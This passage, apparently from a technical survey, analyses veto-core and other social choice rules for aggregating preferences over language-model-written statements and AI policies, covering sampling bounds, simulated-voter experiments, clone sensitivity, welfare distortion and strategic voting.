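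For each sampled statement, the draws have to represent only one coalition and one set of texts, instead of every possible coalition. The number of samples needed therefore doesn't depend on the number of voters, just as an opinion poll doesn't need more respondents in a larger country.

### Why a good statement is easier to write than to identify

The texts that no coalition blocks have a total probability of at least ε, so each sample has at least that chance of being one of them. The chance that m samples miss them all is at most

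(1 − ε)^m.

The Habermas Machine's first round has 16 drafts. With ε = 0.1, a batch of that size contains an unblocked statement at least 81% of the time, and about 30 drafts raise that to 95%. The number of drafts needed for a given probability grows in proportion to 1/ε.

Working out which sample is the good one takes a number of samples that grows in proportion to 1/ε². Suppose the model writes only two texts, and half the voters prefer each. If it writes the first text 52% of the time, only the first is in the core with a slack of 0.01, and if it writes the first text 48% of the time, only the second is. A handful of samples will almost certainly include both texts, but it takes about 2,500 to tell with reasonable confidence which one is more common. Similarly, if the model writes both texts equally often and 52% of the voters prefer one of them, the algorithm has to question about 2,500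 randomly drawn voters to tell which one.

Chooi and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable, both in the number of samples and in the number of questions to voters. Their algorithm matches this lower bound up to a logarithmic factor. At ε = 0.1, their formula gives about 10,800 statements for a 95% chance of success, which is far too many for anyone to search through for a least favourite.

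Voters could instead compare two statements at a time, carrying the worse one forward to the next comparison. With 20 statements and 19 voters, this takes 190 comparisons, and Chooi and colleagues prove that no method always works with fewer. With 10,800 statements, it would take about 58 million, so a model would have to predict most of the answers.

### A test with simulated voters

The experiment used far fewer samples, and a language model simulated all the voters. Chooi and colleagues drew each electorate of 100 personas from a pool of 815 fictional American adults, whose profiles included occupation, religion and political views. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote one statement from each persona's point of view and then ranked all 100 statements as each persona.

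The researchers ran the voting rules on a random sample of 20 voters and 20 statements, then calculated the winner's critical epsilon against all 100 voters and all 100 statements. They repeated this about 40 times for each of six topics, the three most polarising and the three least polarising from a list of 13.

They used veto by consumption to represent the veto core. Under this rule, all voters eat away at their least favourite options at once. They compared it with four standard rules, including instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the statement with the fewest first choices. The table gives the mean critical epsilons.

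| Topic | Veto by consumption | Borda | Schulze | Instant runoff | Plurality | Random statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.0008 | 0.0075 | 0.0108 | 0.0203 | 0.0865 | 0.0609 |
| Electoral College | 0.0000 | 0.0023 | 0.0040 | 0.0233 | 0.0460 | 0.0108 |
| Healthcare | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.0030 | 0.0063 | 0.0158 | 0.0082 |
| Policing | 0.0003 | 0.0015 | 0.0040 | 0.0133 | 0.0268 | 0.0103 |
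| Environment | 0.0000 | 0.0014 | 0.0033 | 0.0086 | 0.0142 | 0.0108 |
| Trust in institutions | 0.0014 | 0.0025 | 0.0033 | 0.0050 | 0.0128 | 0.0072 |

The rules ranked in the same order on every topic. With 100 voters and 100 statements, critical epsilon moves in steps of 0.01, so the 0.0003 for healthcare means veto by consumption missed the core by one step in one run out of 40. Plurality did worse than a random pick on every topic. With 20 voters and 20 statements, a statement probably needs only a few first choices to win under plurality, even if many other voters dislike it.

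Most of the differences between the rules are small because most statements were in the core to begin with, about 58% on abortion and between 71% and 74% on the other topics. The prompt may have contributed, since it instructed every persona to write a "bridging" statement that aimed for common ground. The rules differ more clearly in how often the winner was in the core. On abortion, this happened in 95% of runs under veto by consumption, 75% under Schulze and 45% under plurality. In the worst 1% of runs on that topic, both Schulze and Borda had critical epsilons of about 0.14 or more.

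The simulated rankings are also less reliable than real ones. When asked to rank all 100 statements at once, models often returned them in the order of the prompt, so the researchers had GPT-5 mini pick the ten most preferred and ten least preferred statements, then do the same with the rest. They also ran the rules on rankings by real people, including votes from Polish local elections, the Eurovision Song Contest and the Habermas Machine's own participants. Borda again had the lowest critical epsilon of the standard rules and plurality the highest, so the ordering doesn't depend on simulated voters.

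### Statements that the model writes itself

A developer could skip the vote and ask a model to write a compromise. Chooi and colleagues tried this with four prompts. The first gave only the topic, the second added the 20 sampled statements, and the third also included the 20 voters' rankings. The fourth gave the topic and descriptions of the 20 voters. The simulated voters then placed each new statement in their rankings.

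With the mixed electorate, all four versions had low critical epsilons, between 0.0025 and 0.0238 on average. Chooi and colleagues conclude that the model's common-ground statements fit the veto core well and beat many standard voting rules. Their figures show the statements beating plurality, but the Schulze method did better than all four versions on four of the six topics. On trust in institutions, a random statement also did better than all four.

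However, the scoring slightly disadvantages new texts. A new text has no weight in the distribution, so a voter who ranks it last prefers 100% of the weighted texts to it, compared with only 99% for an original statement ranked last. This can raise a new text's critical epsilon by as much as 0.01, which is more than the gap between the Schulze method and the two best-informed versions on any topic.

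Changing the electorate had a much larger effect. The researchers used keywords in the profiles to sort the personas into 431 progressives and 255 conservatives, with 129 in neither group, and repeated the experiment with each group alone. The table gives the mean critical epsilons for abortion.

| Method | Mixed voters | Conservatives | Progressives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0013 | 0.0000 |
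| Model given the topic only | 0.0103 | 0.2775 | 0.0185 |
| Model also given the statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 | 0.0095 |
| Model given statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 | 0.0055 |
| Model given voter descriptions | 0.0030 | 0.1065 | 0.0058 |
| Random persona's statement, added the same way | 0.0700 | 0.1360 | 0.2205 |

With conservative voters, three of the four versions did worse than a statement from a random persona. The model's default compromise on abortion evidently suited progressives far better, and giving the model 20 conservatives' statements and rankings didn't correct this much. Giving it descriptions of the voters helped most, but the critical epsilon was still about 80 times as high as under veto by consumption.

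The decline was steepest on abortion but also occurred on other topics. All four versions did worse with conservative voters than with mixed ones on the Electoral College and the environment, and three did worse on policing. On the environment, a model that saw only the topic did about ten times worse. Descriptions of the voters helped here too, keeping the average critical epsilon below 0.01 on every topic except abortion.

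When the model was used to choose a statement instead of writing one, it did worse with more information about the voters. Given all 100 statements on abortion from the mixed electorate, its choices averaged 0.0013, almost as good as veto by consumption. When it was also given 20 voters' rankings of the statements, the average worsened to 0.0593, about the same as a random pick. The model apparently couldn't combine the rankings properly, something a voting rule does with simple arithmetic.

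### Publishing several statements instead of one

All these methods look for one text that nobody has strong grounds to reject. Blair and Larson also seek such a text when they build a statement token by token, although their Nash-welfare version draws it from a lottery. If the groups' views are incompatible, the best text may have very little content. Generative social choice avoids this by producing a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict one another. The list can then include a minority's own view, with no need for a compromise text.

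Fish, Gölz and colleagues, in *Generative Social Choice*, give each of k statements an equal share of the participants to represent. With 100 participants and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. If 60 of them want only a and 40 want only b, a proportional slate has three statements for a and two for b. The process builds the slate one statement at a time:

1. Ask the model for the statement that does best for a group of 20, judged by the least satisfied person in that group.
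2. Add it to the slate and assign it to the 20 people who like it most.
3. Set those 20 aside and repeat with the others.

The process guarantees what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. Suppose a group of 20 people would all rate some possible statement at 5 or higher on a scale from 0 to 6. In the first round that sets any of them aside, all 20 are still available, so the model could write that statement. Whatever it writes must therefore satisfy the 20 people it sets aside in that round at least as well, so any group member among them gets a statement they rate at 5 or higher.

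The guarantee covers only one member of the group, and a group of fewer than 20 has no claim. When a single statement is chosen, only the whole population is large enough to make a claim, but the veto core still lets smaller coalitions block some statements.

Fish and colleagues tried the process on abortion policy. They collected detailed opinions from 100 US residents and used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to produce five statements. They then surveyed 100 other residents and matched 20 of them to each statement. Eighty-four of the 100 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave a rating below "well".

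In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) replace the fixed number of statements with a word limit. In their example, nine of ten people hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite. A slate with one short statement for each opinion would represent everyone, but it would misleadingly suggest an even split. Their rule gives the majority's opinion nine tenths of the space. It produced more proportional slates than four simpler methods in tests on drug reviews and on an online discussion about improving a city.

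Building a slate requires the language model to find the best possible statement for a group, whereas Chooi and colleagues' veto-core method needs only ordinary samples from the model. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that finding the best statement takes many calls to the model in practice. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4o couldn't reliably pick out a group of people likely to agree, so they used a separate clustering method for that step.

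The process also relies on the model to predict how people would rate statements they haven't seen. In Fish and colleagues' test, the predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. When two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 87% of the time. Boehmer and colleagues prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as such errors grow.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that language models predict people's preferences poorly on contested topics, where such methods would be most useful. The same doubt applies to Chooi and colleagues' simulated voters and to the first round of the Habermas Machine. In its second round, participants rank the statements themselves, so a wrong prediction can keep a good statement off their ballot but can't change their votes.

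## How the measure over options shapes the result

If a group can veto 40% of the options, what it can block depends on how the options are counted. Alamdari and colleagues count policies by volume, while Chooi and colleagues count texts by how often a model writes them. Whoever lists the actions or sets up the model can therefore change the result without changing anyone's preferences.

### Copying an action

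In the running example, 60 voters want only a and 40 want only b. Suppose the designer lists b as two actions, b₁ and b₂, that do the same thing. This could happen innocently, since a designer in the warehouse problem could list inspecting one warehouse as a single action or as two, one for each inspection team. The system can achieve nothing new, but the segment of policies becomes a triangle, and the policies that play a often take up a smaller share of the triangle than they did of the segment.

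Let p be the probability of a. The majority prefers the policies that play a more often, which fill (1 − p)² of the triangle, and it blocks p if they fill more than 40%. The minority prefers the policies that play a less often, and it blocks p if they fill more than 60%. The veto core therefore contains only the policies for which

(1 − p)² = 0.4, or p = 1 − √0.4 ≈ 0.37.

Before the split, the veto core had p = 0.6. Max-quantile gives both groups the same rank, so after the split (1 − p)² = 0.5 and p falls from 0.5 to about 0.29. If the designer splits *a* instead, p rises to √0.6, or about 0.77, in the veto core and to about 0.71 under max-quantile.

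With five copies of b, the veto core has p = 0.17, and with ten it has p = 0.09. Copying both actions equally also changes the result. When the groups are directly opposed, the core's p is the value that exceeds the probability of a in 60% of all policies. With 50 copies of each action, almost all policies choose each side about half the time, so the core has p = 0.51. With a 90% majority, p would still be only 0.56.

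Nash welfare stays at p = 0.6 however many copies there are, because it depends only on the voters' returns. The same is true of core stability. Adding up the rewards is also unaffected by copying, but it gives the majority everything.

Copies have an even larger effect when the system must choose one item from a short list. With only a and b on the list, the majority can veto b, and a wins. If the list also includes a copy of b, the minority prefers two thirds of the options to a. This is more than the 60% it needs to block a, so a version of b wins. In the same way, a group of 10% could defeat the favourite of the other 90% by putting ten versions of its own option on the list.

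Adding copies of an option can also change the result under other rules. Under the plain veto rule, the option that the fewest voters rank last wins. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) shows that any option can win under this rule if someone adds enough copies of it, because one copy will then be nobody's last choice. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that copies of the loser can reverse any two-option Borda result, provided at least one voter prefers the loser. If *a* initially beats *b*, voters who prefer *b* rank the copies of *b* between *b* and *a*, which widens *b*'s lead on their ballots. The other voters rank the copies below both, which leaves *a*'s lead on their ballots unchanged.

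Alamdari and colleagues discuss computation and strategic voting as limitations of their approach, but not its dependence on how the designer lists the actions.

### Adding actions that nobody wants

Unwanted actions weaken the veto core's guarantees without favouring one side. Suppose the running example has a third action, c, that is worth nothing to anyone. With zero slack, the voters together block every policy that plays c. But each group can now block less on its own. A policy doesn't have to give the group as much above its minimum before the policies the group prefers make up too small a share of the options for it to block. The core widens from p = 0.6 to every p between 0.37 and 0.77. With 98 unwanted actions, it runs from 0.009 to 0.995 and excludes almost no value of p.

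Ranks become equally uninformative. If a group values only one of 100 actions, a policy that plays this action with probability p has a rank of

1 − (1 − p)⁹⁹.

At p = 0.05, the group gets what it wants one time in 20, yet it prefers the policy to 99.4% of the alternatives (a rank of 0.994), because the average policy plays each action only 1% of the time. The general guarantee of a rank of at least 1/e is even weaker, since a policy can meet it by playing the group's action just 0.5% of the time. A high rank therefore guarantees a group little, but the selected policy may be much better. If only two groups were competing, for example, max-quantile would still choose p = 0.5.

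On a short list, an unwanted option can change the winner. In Ianovski and Kondratev's example with three options, 60 people rank a, b, c and 40 rank b, c, a, and the core contains only b. Everyone prefers b to c, but if the organiser deletes c, the minority loses its veto and a wins. In *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation*, Kondratev and Ianovski (2024) judge veto-based rules by three properties, one of which is independence of unanimous losers. The proportional veto core lacks this property. With only a and b on the list, the core contains only a, but adding an option that everyone ranks last enlarges it to a and b.

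### Replacing volume with a sampling distribution

One remedy is to give copies a shared weight. For policies, the designer could replace the uniform distribution over the triangle with one that first draws p uniformly and then divides the remaining probability between b₁ and b₂. The veto core would then return to p = 0.6. But the designer has to know which actions are copies, and real actions are often similar without being identical.

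A language model can make this adjustment without anyone identifying the copies. If it writes b in two wordings that together appear as often as b did before, their combined weight equals b's original weight. A message's weight then depends on how often the model writes it, not on how many ways it can be worded.

Suppose the only texts are a and b, and the system has to publish one of them. With negligible slack, a group can secure its own text if

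(its share of the voters) + (its text's share of the output) > 1.

The 60 voters who want a therefore win if the model writes a more than 40% of the time, and the 40 who want b win if it writes b more than 60% of the time. Adding one percentage point to an option's share of the output helps it as much as adding one percentage point to its share of the voters.

Chooi and colleagues regard this dependence on frequency as an advantage. They imagine a model that writes 100 statements, of which 99 are neutral and one insults a minority. Voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable, and a slight majority prefers the insult. A clone-independent rule such as the Schulze method treats the neutral statements as a single option, so the insult wins. Under the veto core, the insult's opponents prefer 99% of the output to it, so just over 1% of voters would be enough to block it.

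The protection disappears if the frequencies are reversed. If the model writes 99 insults and one neutral statement, just over 1% of the voters can block the neutral one. If it writes both kinds equally often and 51% of the voters prefer the insults, the veto core selects an insult, as the Schulze method does. The example therefore supports taking frequency into account only when the model's usual output is acceptable.

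Chooi and colleagues also call clone independence brittle, because it applies only when every voter treats the options as copies. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, supports them in the worst case. Two candidates are perfect clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. Delemazure measures how far a pair is from being perfect clones by the share of voters who don't rank them next to each other, or by the average number of places separating them on a ballot. With four or more candidates, the Schulze method and two other clone-independent rules can violate independence even when the pair is arbitrarily close to perfect.

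Such failures are less common in practice. Delemazure studied Scottish local elections, mini-jury deliberations and figure-skating competitions. The closer two candidates were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the winner, especially under the clone-independent rules. So clone independence still offers some protection against near-copies, such as paraphrases.

Clone independence also does not specify which copy should win, which matters if versions of b differ in ways voters care about. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, study a stricter axiom that also covers this choice, and find that most familiar clone-independent rules violate it.

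### Who chooses the distribution

Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a base model, which has not had the later training that shapes a chatbot's behaviour, because earlier research found such models more politically moderate. A developer could also train a model specifically for this purpose.

Moderation on average doesn't guarantee neutrality on a particular question. In Chooi and colleagues' experiment, a trained model's default compromise on abortion did far worse with conservative voters than with mixed ones. A developer who wanted b to win the two-text vote could change the prompt, filter the drafts or train the model further until b made up 61% of the output. The 40 voters who want b would then win, even with every ballot counted correctly. In an evenly divided population, shifting the output by a few percentage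 points would be enough.

Outsiders could check for this by sampling the model, but they would need access to the exact model and prompt, and they would have to agree on which texts favour which side. Fixing the distribution before anyone knows the voters' preferences would make deliberate tilting harder, but it wouldn't remove an existing bias.

Chooi and colleagues also suggest a method that leaves less of the choice to the developer. The system draws a random voter and asks the model to write from that person's point of view, as in their experiment, so each group's share of the texts roughly matches its share of the voters.

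When each voter contributes one text, group size counts twice. Suppose there are 100 voters, and 60 of them prefer all 60 of their side's texts to the other 40. This majority has 60% of the voters and 60% of the texts, so it can block every text from the minority. The minority keeps some influence over which of the majority's texts wins. If its 40 members agree on a ranking, they can block 39 of the majority's texts, leaving the 21 they dislike least. Asking each simulated voter for a statement that seeks common ground may soften the conflict, but the result then depends on how the model interprets that request.

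### Weights that follow utilities

Volume can also give too little weight to the options people care about. Chooi and colleagues describe 100 voters choosing a number between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine like only 0, and one likes only 1. Single points have no volume, so a rule based on volume may ignore both 0 and 1.

One proposal is to weight each option by how much utility it gives the voters. This method first scales each voter's utilities to add up to 1 across all options, then sets each option's weight to its average scaled utility across voters. A coalition then needs more voters to block an option that many people value highly.

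With only a and b to choose from, the weights in the running example are 0.6 and 0.4. Option a wins because 60% of the voters prefer it and it has 60% of the weight. Chooi and colleagues prove more generally that if a share of at least x + ε of the voters rank every option in a set above all options outside it, and the set has more than 1 − x of the total utility, then the core lies within that set. Their corollary for a single option requires only a share x of the utility. That can't be right, since at x = 0.3 it would make both a and b the only option in the core. The corollary should require more than 1 − x, as the general result does.

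The results are better for policies that mix the two actions, where weighting by utility moves the veto core only from p = 0.6 to about 0.65. But splitting b lowers p to about 0.46, because the split changes the volume that the weights multiply.

The method also lacks affine invariance. In the earlier choice between a and b alone, we can add 1.5 to the majority's utility from each option without changing anyone's preferences. The majority then values a at 2.5 and b at 1.5, which scale to 0.625 and 0.375. The total weight of a falls to 0.375 and that of b rises to 0.625, so the minority can block a and b wins.

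### The weighted veto core

Kizilkaya and Kempe turn these choices into explicit inputs. In their general veto core, every voter and every option has a weight, and each set of weights adds up to 1. A coalition T whose members all prefer a set B of options to c now blocks c if

(weight of T) + (weight of B) > 1.

At least one option always survives the vetoes, whatever the weights. Weighting all voters equally and all options equally gives the proportional veto core. Weighting each option by the share of voters who rank it first instead gives the plurality veto core.

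Voter weights can be used to measure how much influence shifts when an action is copied. In the original two-action example, the core plays a with a probability equal to the majority's total weight. Splitting b therefore has the same effect as keeping the original actions and cutting the majority's weight from 60% to 37%. Few people would accept that cut if someone proposed it openly. There may be good reasons for unequal voter weights, such as giving two organisations an equal say regardless of their size, and the general core at least makes the weights visible.

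The plurality core solves the problem of copies. If b has several copies, they divide the first places that b would have had, so their combined weight remains 0.4. Options that nobody ranks first have no weight, so unwanted options don't matter either. But an option that more than half the voters rank first always wins, because those voters are more than half the electorate and their favourite has more than half the weight.

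For policies, this brings back the outcome the veto core was meant to prevent. The majority's favourite policy, p = 1, gets a weight of 0.6, so the majority blocks everything else. The table shows the probability of a in the veto core under each measure.

| Measure over policies | Original actions | After splitting b |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Volume, with copies sharing a weight | 0.60 | 0.60 |
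| Volume multiplied by utility | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| First-place shares | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A neutral rule can weight options unequally, provided the weights don't favour any option in advance. The plurality core takes its weights from the ballots, so swapping the names of two options swaps their weights too. It is therefore a counterexample to Chooi and colleagues' argument that any neutral rule must implicitly weight all options equally.

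Weights between the two extremes are also possible. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-Approval Veto*, weight each option by how many voters rank it among their top k. In the earlier example, 60% of voters rank five options a, b, c, d, e and 40% rank them in reverse. At k = 1, the core contains only a. At k = 2 it contains only b, and from k = 3 upwards it contains b and c, as it does with equal weights.

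A coalition is protected if it can exclude a set of options that all its members rank below all others. With equal weights on m options, it can do this if its share of the voters is larger than the set's share of the m options. Under k-approval weights, it can do this if its share of the voters is larger than the size of the set divided by k. A group that shares a single worst option therefore needs more than half the voters at k = 2, and more than a tenth at k = 10.

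The problem of copies returns once k exceeds 1. Suppose there are two options, k = 2, and a beats b by 60 votes to 40. If we add a copy of b that everyone ranks just below the original, the majority's top two are a and b, while the minority's are b and its copy. b and its copy now have 70% of the weight, so the minority, with 40% of the voters, can block a.

Another drawback of first-place shares is that the core can include options that everyone ranks below another option. Kizilkaya and Kempe give an example with two voters who have different first choices but the same second choice. Both voters prefer this second choice to some other options, but it has no weight because nobody ranks it first. The voters' combined weight is exactly 1, and blocking requires more than 1, so every option stays in the core.

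Rossi fixes this by adding a small equal amount to every option's weight and rescaling the total to 1. All the voters together can then block any option if they agree on a better one. If the addition were fixed, enough copies would still change the result. At 0.001 per option, 502 copies of b would defeat a in the running example, and a language model could write that many in minutes. But Rossi requires the addition to shrink as the number of options grows, to preserve the plurality core's low distortion. With 100 voters, the additions then total only about 1% of the weight, however many copies there are.

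## What these rules give up

### Majority rule

No rule that always picks from the proportional veto core can meet the majority criterion, which requires choosing an option that more than half the voters rank first. With m options, a coalition of more than 1/m of the voters can exclude an option from the core if they all rank it last. A 40% minority that ranks the majority's favourite last can therefore exclude it when there are at least three options, and a 10% minority can do so when there are at least 11. Such a rule also fails the Condorcet criterion, because the majority's favourite beats every rival head to head.

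The winner may be an option that nobody likes much. Kondratev and Ianovski give an example with five voters and six options:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | c, b, d, e, a, f |
| 2 | c, b, f, a, d, e |
| 3 | c, f, d, e, a, b |
| 4 and 5 | b, f, a, d, e, c |

Each voter can veto one option, which removes f, e, b and c. Voters 2, 4 and 5 can together veto three options and all prefer b, f and a to d, so they block d. Only a is left, although three of the five voters rank c first and nobody ranks a higher than third. The Borda count would rank even d above a.

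Whether this is acceptable depends on what the losing side can do. If c is an environmental treaty that countries are free to reject, Kondratev and Ianovski expect the diplomats who rank it last to leave. The case for the majority's choice is stronger if c is a president. Chooi and colleagues accept the loss of majority rule because the veto core gives an explicit guarantee to coalitions of every size, including majorities. The majority also loses less when a policy can mix actions. In the running example of 60 voters against 40, it gets its preferred action, a, 60% of the time.

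### Total welfare

Metric distortion measures how much total welfare a rule can lose by using only voters' rankings. Voters and options are modeled as points in a space, and a voter is worse off the farther away the chosen option is. An option's distortion is its total distance from all voters divided by the best option's total, in whichever arrangement fits the rankings and makes this ratio largest.

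No rule that picks a single option from rankings can guarantee a distortion below 3. Suppose 100 voters split evenly between options x and y, which are two units apart. The 50 who prefer x might be at x, while the other 50 are midway and only just prefer y. The voters' total distance is then 50 from x and 150 from y. The rankings would look the same if the two sides swapped roles, so whichever option the rule picks could be the one with three times the total distance.

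The plurality veto core, which weights options by their first-place votes, achieves this limit of 3. If w is in this core, we can pair each voter v with a voter u, using each voter as u exactly once, so that v likes w at least as much as u's favourite. Then w is no farther from v than u's favourite is. Let x be the best option. The distance from v to u's favourite is at most the distance from v to x, plus the distance from x to u, plus the distance from u to u's favourite. This last distance is no more than the distance from u to x, so the distance from v to w is at most the distance from v to x plus twice the distance from u to x. Summed over all voters, the total distance to w is at most three times the total distance to x.

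For the proportional veto core, Kizilkaya and Kempe prove that the worst case is exactly 2m − 1 for m options, which is 9 for five options and 199 for 100. If w is in this core, at least 1/m of the voters prefer it to the best option x, since otherwise the rest could block w with x alone. The distance from each of these voters to x is at least half the distance from x to w. This gives a lower bound on the cost of x, but the bound gets weaker as m grows.

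An example with five options comes close to the limit. Suppose 79 of 100 voters stand at x, and the other 21 stand one unit away, midway between x and a cluster of four similar options, which they slightly prefer. Everyone ranks the four in the same order. The 21 rank x last and have more than a fifth of the votes, so they block it. The 79 can't block the best option in the cluster, because they have less than the 80% they would need. That option wins, although its total distance from the voters is 179, compared with 21 for x. If the cluster were a single option, x would win.

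One reply is that distortion is calculated from a sum of costs, which requires comparing costs between people. Another is that the worst case may be rare. Rossi simulated 500 elections, each with 40 options and 400 voters in four clusters. As the options' weights moved from first-place shares towards equality, the worst-case guarantee weakened, but average distortion fell because central options won more often.

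Policies that mix actions can also reduce welfare. In the running example, p = 0.6 gives an average return of 0.52, compared with 0.6 when the system always plays a. If b were worth 100 to each minority voter, always playing b would give an average of 40, while p = 0.6 would give only 16.4. A developer who could measure these stakes would have a strong reason to depart from proportional shares.

### Choosing a point between the two cores

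The k-approval veto rule lets a designer choose how much welfare to risk in exchange for more protection. It works like Serial Veto, but each option starts with one point for every voter who ranks it in their top k, and each voter has k vetoes. Setting k to 1 gives the plurality core, and setting it to m gives the proportional core. Kizilkaya and Kempe prove that the worst-case distortion is 2k + 1 for k below m.

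Suppose a share t of the voters all rank option c last. If k is below m, only the other voters can have c in their top k, so c has at most (1 − t)/k of the total weight. The group can block c if t is larger than this bound, which happens whenever t is above 1/(k + 1). At k = 2, just over a third of the voters is enough, although the general bound given earlier requires more than half. The table gives the figures for ten options.

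| k | Share needed to exclude a shared last choice | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 50% | 3 |
| 2 | More than 33% | 5 |
| 4 | More than 20% | 9 |
| 9 | More than 10% | 19 |
| 10 | More than 10% | 19 |

No rule can give this kind of protection with less distortion. Suppose a rule lets every group larger than a share t of the voters exclude an option that all its members rank last. Suppose also that slightly more than t of the voters are midway between x and all the other options, and the rest are at x. If the voters in the middle rank x last, the rule must reject x, and the distortion is about 2/t − 1, which equals 2k + 1 when t is 1/(k + 1). Kizilkaya and Kempe leave open whether their rule has the best trade-off when groups share several bad options. The same argument appears to extend to that case.

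A higher k does not do better even on measures that focus on badly off voters. If we judge an option by its distance from the worst-off voter, Kizilkaya and Kempe show that the distortion is at most 3 for every k, and that any Pareto-efficient option meets the same bound. If we judge it by the median voter's distance, the distortion is at most 5 for k = 1 but has no limit for higher k. For example, if 60% of voters stand at x and the other 40% rank it last, the 40% can exclude it. The median voter's distance then rises from zero to a positive number, an infinite ratio. They conclude that capturing minority protection in this framework may require a more nuanced objective.

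Rossi extends the rule to any points scheme that gives one point for first place and at most one for each lower place. The distortion is at most 1 plus twice the total points on a ballot. If each place is worth half as much as the one above, that total is below 2, so the distortion is below 5 however long the list is.

Rossi adds a small, equal amount to each option's weight, which restores Pareto efficiency to the plurality core without raising its distortion. With n voters, first-place shares come in steps of 1/n, so a coalition that can block an option has at least 1/n more weight than it needs. Small enough additions can't use up this margin, so every blocked option stays blocked. The new core therefore lies inside the old one and keeps its distortion limit of 3. For 100 voters and five options, each addition must be below about 0.0025.

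If two voters share a second choice and each one's favourite is the other's last choice, the new core contains only the shared second choice. But an option always wins if more than half the voters rank it first.

### Honest reporting

According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a rule uses voters' rankings to pick one option, and any of three or more options can win, the rule is strategy-proof only if a single voter dictates the result. Alamdari and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for choosing policies.

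With two actions, lying doesn't help under the veto core or max-quantile. A voter can only claim to want a or b, and a false claim never moves the policy in their favour. With a third action, c, voters can gain by exaggerating. Suppose one voter values only a and another values only b. If both are honest, max-quantile plays a and b half the time each. If the first voter claims that c is worth 0.9 as much as a, any policy that avoids b looks nearly ideal for them. The even split then falls from a rank of 0.75 to 0.28 in their reported preferences, so max-quantile raises the probability of a to 69%.

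Exaggeration also works under other rules. In the running example with an unwanted third action, the volume version of Borda plays action a 60% of the time. If all 60 majority voters claim that action c is worth 0.9, it plays action a 94% of the time.

Voters can also gain by exaggerating under every rule that picks from the veto core of policies. In the example with two voters, the core with no slack contains the policies that play a between 29% and 71% of the time and never play c. This range shrinks to between 67% and 71% if the voter who wants a exaggerates, and to between 29% and 33% if the voter who wants b does. Whatever policy the rule picks from honest reports, at least one of the two voters can do better by lying.

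Under Nash welfare, a group can gain by understating how much it values a compromise. When policy c is worth 0.9 to both groups, the rule always plays it. If the majority claims that c is worth only 0.5 to them, the rule plays policy a 20% of the time and policy c 80%, and the majority's true return rises from 0.90 to 0.92.

These examples support the conjecture, but the rule that mixes every voter's favourite policy in equal parts is strategy-proof. A voter's report affects only their own part, so lying can't help. In the running example, the result is p = 0.6. But the rule ignores compromises. It would still play a 60% of the time and b 40% even if c were worth 0.9 to everyone. The conjecture can therefore hold only if a reasonable rule must also be Pareto optimal, or meet some similar condition.

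Alamdari and colleagues argue that manipulation would be difficult if the system learned rewards by observing behaviour. A voter would have to act so that the learned rewards produced a policy ranking that favoured them. The argument is plausible when the system learns from activities that matter to the voter. Someone who drives badly to mislead a system still has to put up with the bad driving, and can't easily predict how it will change the final policy.

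The argument is much weaker when people know that a developer is training on their feedback. Suppose the system infers rewards from noisy comparisons, and an honest voter who wants only a picks it over b or c 95% of the time. The voter can make c look worth 0.9 by picking a over c 57% of the time and c over b 93% of the time. The voter loses nothing by answering this way, because they don't have to live with c. A campaign could tell its supporters to praise everything except b, and they wouldn't need to understand the rule. Under max-quantile, a single exaggerated report can be enough to change the result, because the result depends on the lowest rank.

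Voters who take turns vetoing can also gain by vetoing dishonestly. Suppose the first voter ranks three options a, b, c, and the second ranks them b, a, c. If both are honest, the first vetoes c and the second vetoes a, so b wins. But if the first vetoes b instead, the second will veto c, and a wins. Both a and b are in the veto core, so the lie only changes which core option wins. Ianovski and Kondratev report from earlier research that honesty may not be an equilibrium under voting by veto, but that equally sophisticated voters can be expected to elect the same option as honest ones.

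### Who counts as a voter

Alamdari and colleagues give each of n agents 1/n of the veto power, but an agent could be a person, an organisation or a whole group. If the two groups in the running example count as one voter each, the veto core has p = 0.5. The minority could then split into two organisations with the same preferences, which would give it two votes out of three and reduce p to a third. With four organisations, p would be a fifth.

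Intermediate weights have the same weakness. Suppose each group's weight is the square root of its size. A group of 10 facing a group of 90 has 25% of the weight, but if it splits into ten groups of one, it has 51%. Any weighting rewards splitting if it gives small groups more than their headcount share, and merging if it gives them less. Only weights proportional to headcount avoid both problems, and a designer can use such weights in Kizilkaya and Kempe's general veto core, which allows voters to be weighted.

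Rules that count people guarantee small groups little. With three actions, a group of 10% that values only one of them is guaranteed it only 5% of the time, and a group of 1% only 0.5%. These rules also create an incentive to invent people, so the developer has to verify that each voter is real. Max-quantile ignores group size, so extra voters with identical preferences don't change the rank it guarantees. But one fake voter with exaggerated preferences can shift the result in a population of any size.

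### Objections to equal treatment

Veto rights protect a group's objections whatever they are about. Suppose policy a serves all users equally well, and policy b gives worse answers to members of a small ethnic group. If 10% of the voters want b and everyone else wants a, the veto core and Nash welfare both use b 10% of the time. A rule that maximizes the sum of rewards on a common scale would never use b.

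The result can be worse if most people don't care. Suppose 10% of the voters want b, the 10% who would suffer from it want a, and the other 80% are indifferent. Alamdari and colleagues set indifferent voters aside, so the two small groups have equal power and the system plays b half the time. Rankings don't record that one side loses far more than the other. Majority rule doesn't reliably protect the people who would suffer either, since the system would always play b if 51% wanted it.

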